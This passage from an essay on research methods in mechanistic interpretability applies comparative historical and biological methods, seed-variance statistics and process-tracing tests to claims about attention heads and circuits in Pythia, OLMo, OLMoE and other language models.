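If the coincidence rate were 90% instead of 50%, the same five models would give only 0.63. Many features of language models are nearly universal, so a researcher cannot assume the lower rate.

This is a good defence of eliminating strict claims, but most claims about architecture concern tendencies. A single state-space model with a focused head would not refute the claim that state-space layers make retrieval heads less focused. Mahoney and Terrie also accept that their kind of research requires removing measurement error from each case, which is difficult when measuring a circuit.

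Ragin (1987), in *The Comparative Method*, agrees with the critics that Mill's methods fail when any one of several causes can produce an outcome. Suppose peasant revolts can result from either land hunger or the rapid commercialisation of farming. Some revolts then occur without land hunger and others without commercialisation, so the method of agreement eliminates both causes. The methods can also fail when causes act together. If revolts need both conditions, a commercialised country without land hunger will have no revolt, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that commercialisation is irrelevant.

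Ragin's solution is to compare whole combinations of causes. In Boolean notation, a capital letter means that a feature is present and a small letter that it is absent. Let A stand for attention layers, C for code in the data and V for short convolutions. If models with ACV and models with ACv all have sharp focus, convolutions make no difference when the other two features are present, and the combinations reduce to one:

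$$ACV + ACv = AC$$

If models with convolutions also have sharp focus whatever their other features, the full result is AC + V, meaning that either A and C together or V alone is enough for sharp focus. Having more than one route to the same outcome is called equifinality.

The number of possible combinations doubles with each additional feature. Three features give 8, while the twelve differences between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, including the type of layer, give 4,096. Historians have to work with the combinations that exist, but researchers who study small networks can train networks with the missing combinations, although not thousands of them.

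Ragin notes that researchers also respond to exceptions by dividing the outcome into types. Clock and pizza networks, for instance, might count as two types of mechanism with different causes. This can lead to a better theory, but a researcher who invents a new type for every exception can protect any theory from refutation. The division is more convincing if it also fits models the researcher had not examined when making it.

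Alexander George and Andrew Bennett recommend combining comparison with process tracing. As Mahoney and Terrie describe it, comparison narrows the list of suspected causes, and process tracing tests those that remain by looking for the intermediate steps between cause and outcome. If a step is missing, the match between cause and outcome was probably a coincidence. Because comparison has already ruled out some causes, the evidence from within the cases does not have to support the conclusion alone.

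### Three models and one task

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) illustrates these arguments. It compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, three transformers that each use about a billion parameters per token. The first two are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. OLMoE is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers has 64 small blocks, called experts, that process each token separately from the others, and a router that picks eight experts for each token.

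Xu tested four tasks:

- **Indirect object:** name the person who receives something, as in the sentence about Anna and Tom in the park.
- **Greater-than:** complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Successor:** continue a sequence of days, months or numbers.
- **Variable binding:** read where two people live, then complete a sentence with the right city for one of them.

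The study picked out groups of heads by what they attend to. The four groups for the indirect-object task were induction heads, previous-token heads, name-mover heads and S-inhibition heads. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. At the end of the prompt, name-mover heads attend to the recipient's name, and S-inhibition heads attend to the giver's name, which the model has to avoid repeating.

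Xu ablated each group by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over the prompts, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control for some of the groups, Xu also ablated ten random sets of other heads, each with the same number of heads as the group and from the same layers. This control matters because removing almost any heads from some layers lowers accuracy.

The table gives the changes on the indirect-object task in percentage points. The random results are averages and standard deviations over the ten sets.

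| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random sets for comparison | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Five S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random sets for comparison | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

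OLMoE's starting accuracy was lower because it often ranked some other word above both people's names. It still ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.6% of prompts, so it rarely confused the two people.

Xu divides the effect of removing each group of heads by the average effect of removing random heads, which makes the name-mover heads in OLMoE seem 34 times as important as random heads. That ratio is misleading because the random average is close to zero, so standard deviations are more informative. The effect for the name-mover heads is 3.4 standard deviations from the random average in OLMoE but only 0.8 in OLMo. For the S-inhibition heads, it is 3.9 in Pythia and 2.7 in OLMo. These figures support reasonably strong claims about each model separately, except for OLMo's name-mover heads, which may be no more important than other heads in the same layers.

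The ten-set control does not cover the previous-token heads, which had the largest effect, a fall of 82 points. That fall is hard to dismiss, but removing random heads can also do a lot of damage. On the successor task, removing five random heads from OLMo's first layer lowered accuracy by an average of 57.5 points. Pythia's previous-token heads are in layers 1 to 7, just after its first layer (layer 0). A random control for those layers would show how much of the damage is specific to these heads.

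The study gives good evidence that the same kind of head can matter a great deal in one model and very little in another, so a researcher who finds a circuit in Pythia should not assume that OLMo has it. The results also show that a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to what it contributes. Pythia has the most selective name-mover head of the three models, yet removing its top five name-mover heads did not hurt its performance. On variable binding, removing five Pythia heads with the expected pattern raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%.

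Pythia also provides an example of interaction. Removing its name-mover heads raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing its S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33. If these effects were additive, removing both groups would have lowered accuracy by 26 points, but it fell by 53. A researcher who tested each group separately would have wrongly ruled out the name-mover heads as a cause.

Some of the contrast between models depends on the measure. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE barely changed its accuracy, but it cut the average difference between the right name's raw score and the wrong name's from 3.95 to 0.95. The model converts these raw scores into probabilities. By that measure, the heads matter in OLMoE as well.

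Xu also reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model shared both the same most important group and the same size of effect. That is a weak finding, because effects would rarely be the same size even in two models with the same mechanism. If size is ignored, previous-token heads were the most important group in five of the 12 combinations.

### Whether the models shared their training data

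A researcher can attribute a difference between OLMo and OLMoE to the mixture of experts only if the models match in other respects. Xu describes both as trained on DCLM, a collection of filtered web text, but the developers report different training data for each. According to AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), that model was trained on Dolma 1.7, a different collection. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) trained their model on a mixture that was about 95% DCLM text by token count, with most of the rest from sources also used in Dolma 1.7.

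| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks that process tokens separately | One per layer | One per layer | 64 per layer, 8 used per token |
| Total parameters | 1.1 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Training data according to Xu | The Pile | DCLM | DCLM |
| Training data according to the developers | The Pile | Dolma 1.7 | DCLM with parts of Dolma 1.7 |
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 2.05 or 3.05 trillion | 5.1 trillion |
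| Extra normalisation in attention | No | No | Yes |

The first figure for OLMo's training tokens comes from *OLMoE* and the second from the model card. OLMo and OLMoE also differ in batch size, weight initialisation and the normalisation used elsewhere in the network.

Several of these differences could affect attention heads, the components that Xu studied. The extra normalisation acts on them directly by rescaling the numbers from which each head computes its attention weights. The data could matter too. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on the two collections, the OLMoE mixture gave clearly better scores on three benchmarks. OLMo and OLMoE therefore match much less closely than Xu's description suggests, and the method of difference does not apply to them.

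### Mixture of experts and previous-token heads

Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models of this size build their mechanisms for such tasks on previous-token heads. Xu suggests they do so because the selection of experts changes from token to token, so the models need a stable way to carry information from one position to the next. The table gives the most important group of heads for each combination and the change in accuracy in points. "Task heads" are those whose attention pattern seemed to suit the task.

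| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token (−82) | S-inhibition (−32) | Name-mover (−18) |
| Greater-than | Task heads (−69) | None with a clear effect on accuracy | Previous-token (−6), just ahead of task heads (−5) |
| Successor | Task heads (−38), then previous-token (−28) | Task heads (−81, against −58 for random heads) | Previous-token (−58), far ahead of task heads (−2) |
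| Variable binding | Task heads (−16), after a correction | Previous-token (−32), just ahead of task heads (−27) | Previous-token (−38), far ahead of task heads (−9) |

The correction for Pythia excludes heads that mainly attend to the first token of the prompt.

The proposal fails as a strict claim. A mixture of experts is not necessary for relying on previous-token heads, because both dense models rely on them most for one task. It is also not sufficient, because removing these heads from OLMoE improved its accuracy on indirect objects.

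The claim fits the data better if it describes a tendency. Previous-token heads came first in three of OLMoE's four tasks (75%) and in two of the dense models' eight (25%). But even if all 12 results were independent, at least three of the five cases would fall among OLMoE's tasks by chance about 15% of the time. The results are not independent, because each model's four results come from a single training run. There are only three training runs, and one of them shows the pattern. If the pattern had nothing to do with architecture, there would still be a one-in-three chance that the model showing it was OLMoE, the only mixture of experts.

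The three supporting results also differ in strength. On greater-than, removing OLMoE's previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points and removing its task heads lowered it by 4.6, but there were eight previous-token heads and only five task heads. When Xu measured the gap between the raw scores for right and wrong answers, removing the task heads had a slightly larger effect. The other two results are much clearer, though they also lack the ten-set control for previous-token heads.

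Xu argues that the indirect-object task is an exception because it consists of copying a name at the end of the prompt, which name-mover heads do directly. This is the kind of refinement that Ragin describes, and it may be right. But variable binding also ends with copying a name, in this case a city's, and OLMoE relied on previous-token heads there. Xu's explanation needs a rule for telling the two tasks apart without knowing the results.

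Xu calls the proposal a starting hypothesis and suggests testing it on other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and DBRX. If they showed the same pattern, the method of agreement would have more than one case to compare, but this would not show that matching dense models behave differently. If they didn't show the pattern, their size could be the reason, since they use at least 13 billion parameters per token.

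A closer test would use two models like a pair that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for another purpose. One was dense and the other was a mixture of experts, but both used the same number of parameters per token, the same data and the same settings, apart from those specific to the experts. Each was trained on 130 billion tokens. Xu reports that previous-token heads form within the first 2% of training, which is about 100 billion tokens for OLMoE, so 130 billion may be enough for the heads to appear, but it may not be enough for both models to learn all four tasks.

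## Measuring how much repeated training runs differ

Suppose a researcher repeats Xu's tests on the matched dense and mixture-of-experts models and finds that only the mixture-of-experts model relies on previous-token heads. The experts could have caused this difference, but so could the different random weights from which the two models started. As a baseline, the researcher needs to measure how much models differ when only the seed changes. If dense models often differ from each other in whether they rely on previous-token heads, a difference between one dense model and one mixture-of-experts model is weak evidence about the effect of experts.

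### The argument against comparing two species

Biologists have the same problem when they compare two species to learn how animals adapt to their surroundings. In *Why Not to Do Two-Species Comparative Studies*, Garland and Adolph (1994) reviewed five years of one physiology journal and counted 49 articles that compared exactly two species, 18 of which drew conclusions about adaptation. In a typical study, researchers predicted that a sandgrouse found in hot, dry regions would control its temperature better than a close relative, and the data partly supported this.

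Garland and Adolph object that any two species will differ in almost any trait if biologists measure enough animals, because the species have evolved separately and random genetic change alone would have made them differ. A prediction about the direction of the difference will therefore come true half the time even if the environment has no effect. That false-positive rate is ten times the 5% that scientists usually accept.

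They add that the two species differ in more than their environment, and liken the design to an experiment in which all the treated rats are male and all the untreated rats female. A test of whether a trait correlates with the environment across species also has $N - 2$ degrees of freedom, which is zero for two species because a straight line always fits two points exactly.

Predicting several traits helps only if they are independent. The probability of getting five predictions right by chance would then be $0.5^5$, or about 3%. But an animal's heart size and stamina are related, and so are a language model's scores on five retrieval benchmarks.

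The argument also applies to mechanisms. The faster of two lizards would have faster muscles half the time by chance. Likewise, if two language models are compared, the one with the better retrieval score would have more sharply focused retrieval heads half the time by chance.

The 50% figure assumes that the researcher knows only the direction of the difference, but its size is also informative if the researcher knows how much repeated runs vary. Researchers can measure this variation by training the same architecture again, whereas biologists can't rerun evolution to see how far two species would drift apart in identical surroundings. Researchers can also match the data and training settings, which removes much of the confounding. Garland and Adolph's objection is therefore very strong against a comparison of two single runs when nobody knows the variation between seeds, and it weakens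 as researchers measure that variation.

They recommend studying more species. They calculate that a biologist who wants a 95% chance of detecting a correlation between a trait and the environment needs about seven species if the correlation is 0.9, about 13 if it is 0.75, and 30 or more if it is 0.5. The same numbers apply to independent models, so a researcher who plots sharpness of focus against the share of attention layers in five models can reliably detect only very strong relationships.

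### How many runs a comparison needs

The arithmetic is slightly different when a mechanism is either present or absent. Suppose it appears in a fraction $p$ of runs, whatever the architecture. A researcher trains one model of each architecture and expects the mechanism only in the first. The probability of seeing exactly that is

$$p(1-p)$$

The opposite result is equally likely, so the two models differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. If the mechanism appears in half of all runs, the models differ 50% of the time and match the prediction 25% of the time. If it appears in 20% or 80% of runs, these figures are 32% and 16%.

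With more runs, the researcher can use a permutation test. If the architecture makes no difference, any $k$ of the $2k$ results could equally well have come from the first architecture. There are $\binom{2k}{k}$ ways to choose them. The most favourable outcome, in which every run of one architecture scores higher than every run of the other, corresponds to only one of these ways. The one-sided p-value therefore cannot fall below

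$$\frac{1}{\binom{2k}{k}}$$

The claim that an architecture usually develops a mechanism needs a different calculation. If the mechanism appears in a fraction $q$ of runs, $k$ independent runs will all show it with probability $q^k$. When all $k$ runs do show it, setting $q^k$ equal to 0.05 gives a 95% lower confidence bound of $0.05^{1/k}$ on $q$.

| Runs per architecture | Smallest possible p-value | Lower bound on frequency if all runs show the mechanism |
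|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1/20 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1/70 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1/252 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 1/48,620 | 0.72 |

At least three runs per architecture are needed to reach the usual 5% threshold, and three are enough only if every run of one architecture has the mechanism and no run of the other does. This often doesn't happen even when the effect is large. If attention layers raise the chance of a mechanism from 20% to 80%, three runs of each architecture reach the threshold only 26% of the time. Five runs of each reach it 38% of the time, and ten reach it 81% of the time.

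The lower bounds matter for claims about a single architecture because a mechanism found in all three transformers tested might still be absent from most transformers trained the same way.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Ordinary test scores can make repeated runs look more alike than they are. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classifier added on top of BERT. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

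McCoy and colleagues then tested pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across training runs, and guessing would give 50%. Comparing one BERT run with one run of another architecture could therefore have shown a large difference in either direction.

These models also seem to have worked differently. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), one group used the syntax of the sentences, while the rest relied on something closer to a list of the words in them. Juneja and colleagues later found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape (regions of low loss in the space of possible weights).

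Pretraining from scratch can be more stable. In the ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent, but individual answers were less so. At the end of training, agreement between runs was only about 0.5 as measured by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were clear outliers, with sudden spikes in loss and unusually low final accuracy. None of the 40 smaller runs were outliers by the same criterion. If two architectures each failed this way in 20% of runs, 32% of comparisons using one run of each would be between a failed run and a normal one.

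The results sometimes form clusters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the rules, most of the 80 six-layer models in one experiment scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

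They also found clusters among runs that started from a pretrained model. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random weights and continued training on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times. The models in one cluster scored near 0% on MMLU because they did not answer in the required format, while those in the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so the split was not visible in the loss.

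A few repeated runs can be misleading when results fall into clusters. If 80% of runs score 100% and the rest score 0%, the average is 80%, a score that no run gets. Three runs will all score 100% about 51% of the time, and the estimated variation between runs will then be zero. Researchers should therefore report each run's result as well as the average, and should not treat close agreement among three runs as proof that the outcome is stable.

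### Where and when a mechanism forms

A mechanism can be stable in one respect and unstable in another. Trott's study of previous-token heads covered nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each head, Trott calculated the average share of attention from each token to the one before it, leaving out the first token of each sentence. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head of each model through 16 checkpoints.

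These heads formed at very consistent times across runs, typically starting between steps 512 and 2,000, or after roughly 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier and became more selective.

Position varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Finding the best previous-token head in layer 3 of a transformer and layer 4 of a hybrid would therefore be no evidence that architecture affects position. A delay from 2 billion to 20 billion tokens, however, would be far outside the variation Trott found.

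The consistent timing may be partly due to the learning-rate schedule that all the models shared. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 that could show smaller differences in timing. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found larger differences in where the heads were, and did test them by ablation. Xu trained an eight-layer model with 51 million parameters six times, on stories that sometimes included a code word to recall later. All six models learned the task. One relied mostly on four heads in the first layer. Removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect. In the other five models, the heads Xu identified were in the last three layers.

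If five in six runs of an architecture put these heads in late layers, two runs will disagree about 28% of the time. A researcher who compared a run with early heads to one run of a different architecture might conclude that the different architecture had moved retrieval to later layers.

Xu also removed the four first-layer heads with the same numbers from one of the other models. Its accuracy fell from 53% to 25%, and Xu concluded that the two models have these heads in common. Head numbers are arbitrary, so that would be a strange coincidence. More likely, removing almost any four first-layer heads from the second model would have lowered its accuracy by a similar amount, but Xu reports no test of other heads in that layer.

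### Random choices in the analysis

Seeds also affect control experiments on a trained model. In the same paper, Xu tested Pythia 1B on a task that requires induction heads, and the intact model was right 4.05% of the time. As a control, Xu removed random heads from the layers that contained the induction heads. With one seed for choosing the heads to remove, accuracy rose to 36.05%.

Xu then drew eight more random sets, which averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Further tests did not explain the very high first result. This variation shows how unreliable a single random control can be, but it does not measure differences between training runs, because all nine sets came from one trained model. In OLMo 1B, the eight new draws had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points, and the original draw was typical. A researcher cannot know in advance whether a single draw will be typical,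 and extra draws take little compute because they involve no training.

In Xu's comparison of three models, removing Pythia's task heads lowered its accuracy on the successor task by 38 points. Removing a random set of heads from the same layers lowered it by 21.0 points on average across ten sets, with a standard deviation of 29.5, and one set lowered it by 73. Given these controls, the 38-point drop is poor evidence that the task heads matter more than other heads in those layers.

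The number of random sets limits the p-value here too. If the chosen heads have a larger effect than all $R$ random sets, the p-value is $1/(R+1)$, the lowest possible. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares each group of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, with 20 random sets, so the minimum is 0.048. For two of the settings it uses 250 sets, which lowers the minimum to 0.004. On a measure of steerability, the random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, and no chosen group did better than all the random sets from the same layers.

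### When large runs cannot be repeated

Few laboratories can train a model the size of Llama ten times. Trott replies to this objection that whether findings generalise is just as important even if it is hard to study. Researchers can estimate variation between seeds in other ways, but each requires an assumption.

Researchers can train small versions of both architectures with many seeds, but this assumes that large runs vary about as much as small ones. Some evidence is encouraging. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how the internal activity of Pythia models changed during training and how well it encoded linguistic information, such as parts of speech. The trajectories had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 across model sizes. But models of different sizes can follow the same average trajectory while their individual runs vary around it by different amounts. Nothing in the 40 smaller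 Pythia runs indicated that two runs at 410 million parameters would be outliers.

Clusters can also appear or disappear with size. In the experiment on forming questions, Zhao and colleagues found a single cluster around 70% for three-layer models and two clusters for six-layer models. On MMLU, the split among the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models disappeared at 1.5 billion parameters, where all the models trained on the same mixture scored around the level of guessing or better. Training at several sizes is safer than training at one because it shows whether the variation changes with size. A comparison of two architectures needs repeated runs of both, because one may be less stable than the other.

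Checkpoints from the large run are often available without further training. Using them in place of new seeds assumes that one model's checkpoints differ as much as separate runs do, which is usually false near the end of training. In the Pythia models, agreement between a checkpoint's answers and the final model's answers kept rising until the end, while agreement between seeds stayed at about 0.5. Late checkpoints therefore understate the variation between runs. They are still useful for rejecting weak claims, because a difference between two architectures is too small to interpret if it is no larger than the differences among one model's last few checkpoints.

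Checkpoints are better for studying the run they came from. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that a model's intermediate checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what it will have memorised by the end of training. Van der Wal and colleagues could also identify the two failed Pythia runs from statistics of the checkpoints' weights, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

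Another option is to borrow a **published variance**, on the assumption that it applies to the new models, task and training procedure. If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$ for both architectures and results are roughly normally distributed, two single runs differ significantly at the 5% level only if the gap exceeds

$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.8\sigma$$

The choice of $\sigma$ can change the conclusion. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for BERT-base and BERT-large on the same task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large, so the required gaps are 2.2 and 6.2 points. A researcher who used the $\sigma$ from BERT-base to judge a gap between BERT-large models could easily mistake chance for a real effect.

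Published figures also depend on the test set. The same paper estimates that, with unlimited test examples, the standard deviation would be 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 points for BERT-large. Most of the variation in BERT-base came from which examples were in the test set, while most of the variation in BERT-large came from real differences in quality between runs. A published variance for accuracy also cannot be used as the variance of a mechanism, such as how sharply an attention head focuses. McCoy's models, for example, had nearly identical accuracy but handled sentences differently.

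Resetting part of a model, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen, takes much less compute than pretraining again, but it works only if the important random variation arises in the reset part. That assumption is reasonable for studying how a model learns to format its answers. It is not reasonable for testing whether an attention head in the middle of Llama would form again, because the untouched layers would still carry the results of the original run and the head would probably still be there.

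If these methods give different estimates, the cautious choice is to use the largest one that plausibly applies.

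## Hoop tests and smoking-gun tests inside each model

Repeated training runs show how much models vary. But to learn how any one of them works, a researcher has to look for evidence inside it, much as a historian using process tracing looks for evidence inside one country. Political scientists sort such evidence with four tests, which Stephen Van Evera named in the 1990s and Andrew Bennett developed further.

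### Four tests and two questions

The value of a piece of evidence depends on how likely it is if the hypothesis is true and how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, illustrates hoop tests and smoking-gun tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which the racehorse trainer John Straker dies from a blow to the head.

A **hoop test** looks for evidence that is almost certain to exist if the hypothesis is true but is fairly common even if it is false. Fitzroy Simpson, the main suspect, carried a possible murder weapon. He would have been an unlikely killer without one, but innocent people carry such things too.

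A **smoking-gun test** checks for evidence that would be very surprising if the hypothesis were false, but that may be missing even if the hypothesis is true. In Collier's example, someone drugged the stable boy by hiding opium in curried mutton from Straker's household. Collier takes this as strong evidence that the plot began in that household.

In a **straw-in-the-wind test**, the evidence is only slightly more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, the bill for an expensive dress in Straker's pocket is weak evidence that he had a financial motive for throwing the race. In a **doubly decisive test**, the evidence is very likely if the hypothesis is true and very unlikely if it is false. Single tests of this kind are rare in social science, but several weaker tests together can sometimes be as decisive.

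Bayes' rule turns the answers to the two questions into an updated probability. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E \mid H) + P(\text{not } H)\,P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, and its probability of passing a hoop test is 0.95 if it is true and 0.5 if it is false. Passing raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or 0.66. Failing lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 0.09. The table gives invented likelihoods for all four tests.

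| Test | Likelihood if true | Likelihood if false | Probability after passing | Probability after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking-gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The starting probability matters as much as the test. If exactly one of Llama's 1,024 heads does a certain job and a researcher picks a head at random, its starting probability is about 0.001. Passing the smoking-gun test in the table would raise this only to about 0.014. A researcher who runs the same test on every head will therefore find many that pass without doing the job, and should test the best candidates again on new prompts.

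### The generalisation behind each test

Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that every test combines an observation from the case with a generalisation that the researcher already accepts. Skocpol, for example, observed that peasants in eastern Prussia had little land and no freedom from their landlords, and concluded that they did not have strong communities. Her conclusion depends on the generalisation that strong peasant communities need both land and freedom from landlords. If the generalisation holds only most of the time, a hoop test or smoking-gun test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test.

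The choice of generalisation can also change how a researcher classifies a clue. Simpson was timid, and Straker's killer struck a savage blow. If timid people never commit savage murders, Simpson fails a hoop test. If they rarely do, his timidity is a straw in the wind and he remains a suspect.

Mahoney adds that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. For example, Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that women had relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, women there should have had good literacy and survival rates, which they did. Few Indian states could have passed this test, so passing it was substantial evidence. Similarly, failing a smoking-gun test is stronger evidence against a hypothesis if the evidence usually turns up when the hypothesis is true.

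Four common kinds of evidence about neural networks fit this scheme.

| Evidence | Usual test | Generalisation behind it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in the right place before the output | Hoop | A component cannot pass on information that it does not have | Many uninvolved components have the same information |
| Loss of the behaviour on ablation | Hoop | Removing a cause removes its effect | Other components compensate |
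| A predicted pattern of specific errors | Smoking-gun | Few other mechanisms would produce these errors | A rival mechanism predicts the same errors |
| Restoration of the behaviour by supplying the proposed signal | Smoking-gun | A lost behaviour rarely returns by accident | Unnatural activity triggers a mechanism that the model does not normally use |

### Activity in the right place

Suppose we hypothesize that a certain head looks up values in a short dictionary. For example, it lets the model answer "84" when a prompt lists "scallops: 84" and asks about scallops. The head must then carry information about the value to the end of the prompt, before the layers that produce the answer. If the head's output is the same for every value, the hypothesis fails.

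Passing the hoop test is weak evidence for a hypothesis if half of the model's heads carry this information. If only 5% of them do, the chance that a false hypothesis passes falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, and passing raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.95. A researcher can measure this share directly instead of relying on a vague judgement of how strict the test is.

Researchers can also check how a component gets its information. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) examined a feature of Pythia 70M that helps the model continue numbered lists. An earlier study had found the feature but not where it came from, because its search kept only components that affected the final answer. Mueller instead searched for whatever affected the feature itself, and found first-layer features that detect particular numbers, second-layer features that detect sequences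 of numbers, and third-layer features that detect increasing sequences.

Even if the evidence supports each link in such a chain, the first component may have no effect on the final answer. In one of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not save the hiker. Mueller expects this to happen quite often in neural networks, because each component has many inputs.

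Mahoney describes a kind of chain that does hold, in which X is necessary for M, M is necessary for Y, and X is therefore necessary for Y. The boulder example is not such a chain, because the hiker needs to duck only if there is a boulder. A researcher who has shown that component A affects B and that B affects the answer should therefore also test the effect of A on the answer.

### Why a true cause can fail an ablation test

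Removing a head that causes a behaviour does not always damage the behaviour. Mueller gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the bottle still breaks if one is taken away, although both are causes. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, a related case, a backup cause has an effect only if the main cause is missing.

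Preemption does occur in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable some attention heads, others become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines this in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model names the person who receives something. Removing the main name-mover heads left most of the model's preference for the right name intact, because backup heads contributed more. The backups' response grew as more of the main circuit was removed. Holding the backups at their normal output prevented this response and reduced the preference by 0.57. Ablating only the main heads would therefore have understated their importance.

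Overdetermination may be less common. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so removing one has at least a small effect.

Even partial compensation makes ablation a much weaker test. Suppose it lowers the probability that removing a true cause does visible damage from 0.95 to 0.6, while the probability of visible damage if the hypothesis is false stays at 0.5. Failing the test then lowers the probability of the hypothesis only from 0.5 to 0.44, instead of to 0.09, which makes ablation a straw-in-the-wind test rather than a hoop test.

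### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components are already active before another component fails, rather than switching on in response. They studied how four chat models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Many other components opposed these neurons even in the intact model, and removing the core signal released that opposition.

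Ahmad and colleagues describe the strength of an intervention as a dose, $\lambda$. They write each statement in a true and a false version. At $\lambda = 1$, a core neuron has its normal activity. At $\lambda = -1$, it has its activity from the other version, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between the two. They find that the contribution of another component $r$ to the verdict is close to a straight line:

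$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight. For example, if $\text{own}_r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 in the intact model and 0.2 after the ablation removes the core signal. This rise of 0.5 hides part of the damage from the ablation.

Of the 81 components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is evidence against a switch, which would do nothing below a threshold and then act suddenly. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

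This way of describing ablation reveals a problem for comparisons between models. Replacing a neuron's activity with the value $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's activity on the two versions and $\Delta$ is its activity on the other version minus its activity on the original. Suppose that a neuron in one model has an activity of 4 on the original and 2 on the other version. Setting it to zero is a dose of −3, far beyond the activity for the opposite answer. If a neuron in a second model has activities of 1 and −1, setting it to zero is a dose of 0, which only removes the signal. A larger drop in the first model would not show that its neuron matters more.

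Comparing models at equal doses is therefore safer than comparing the results of setting components to zero. To find causes that a single ablation misses, Mueller also recommends removing known components before searching for backups, and adding a component's activity where it is normally absent to see whether the behaviour appears.

### Evidence that one step caused the next

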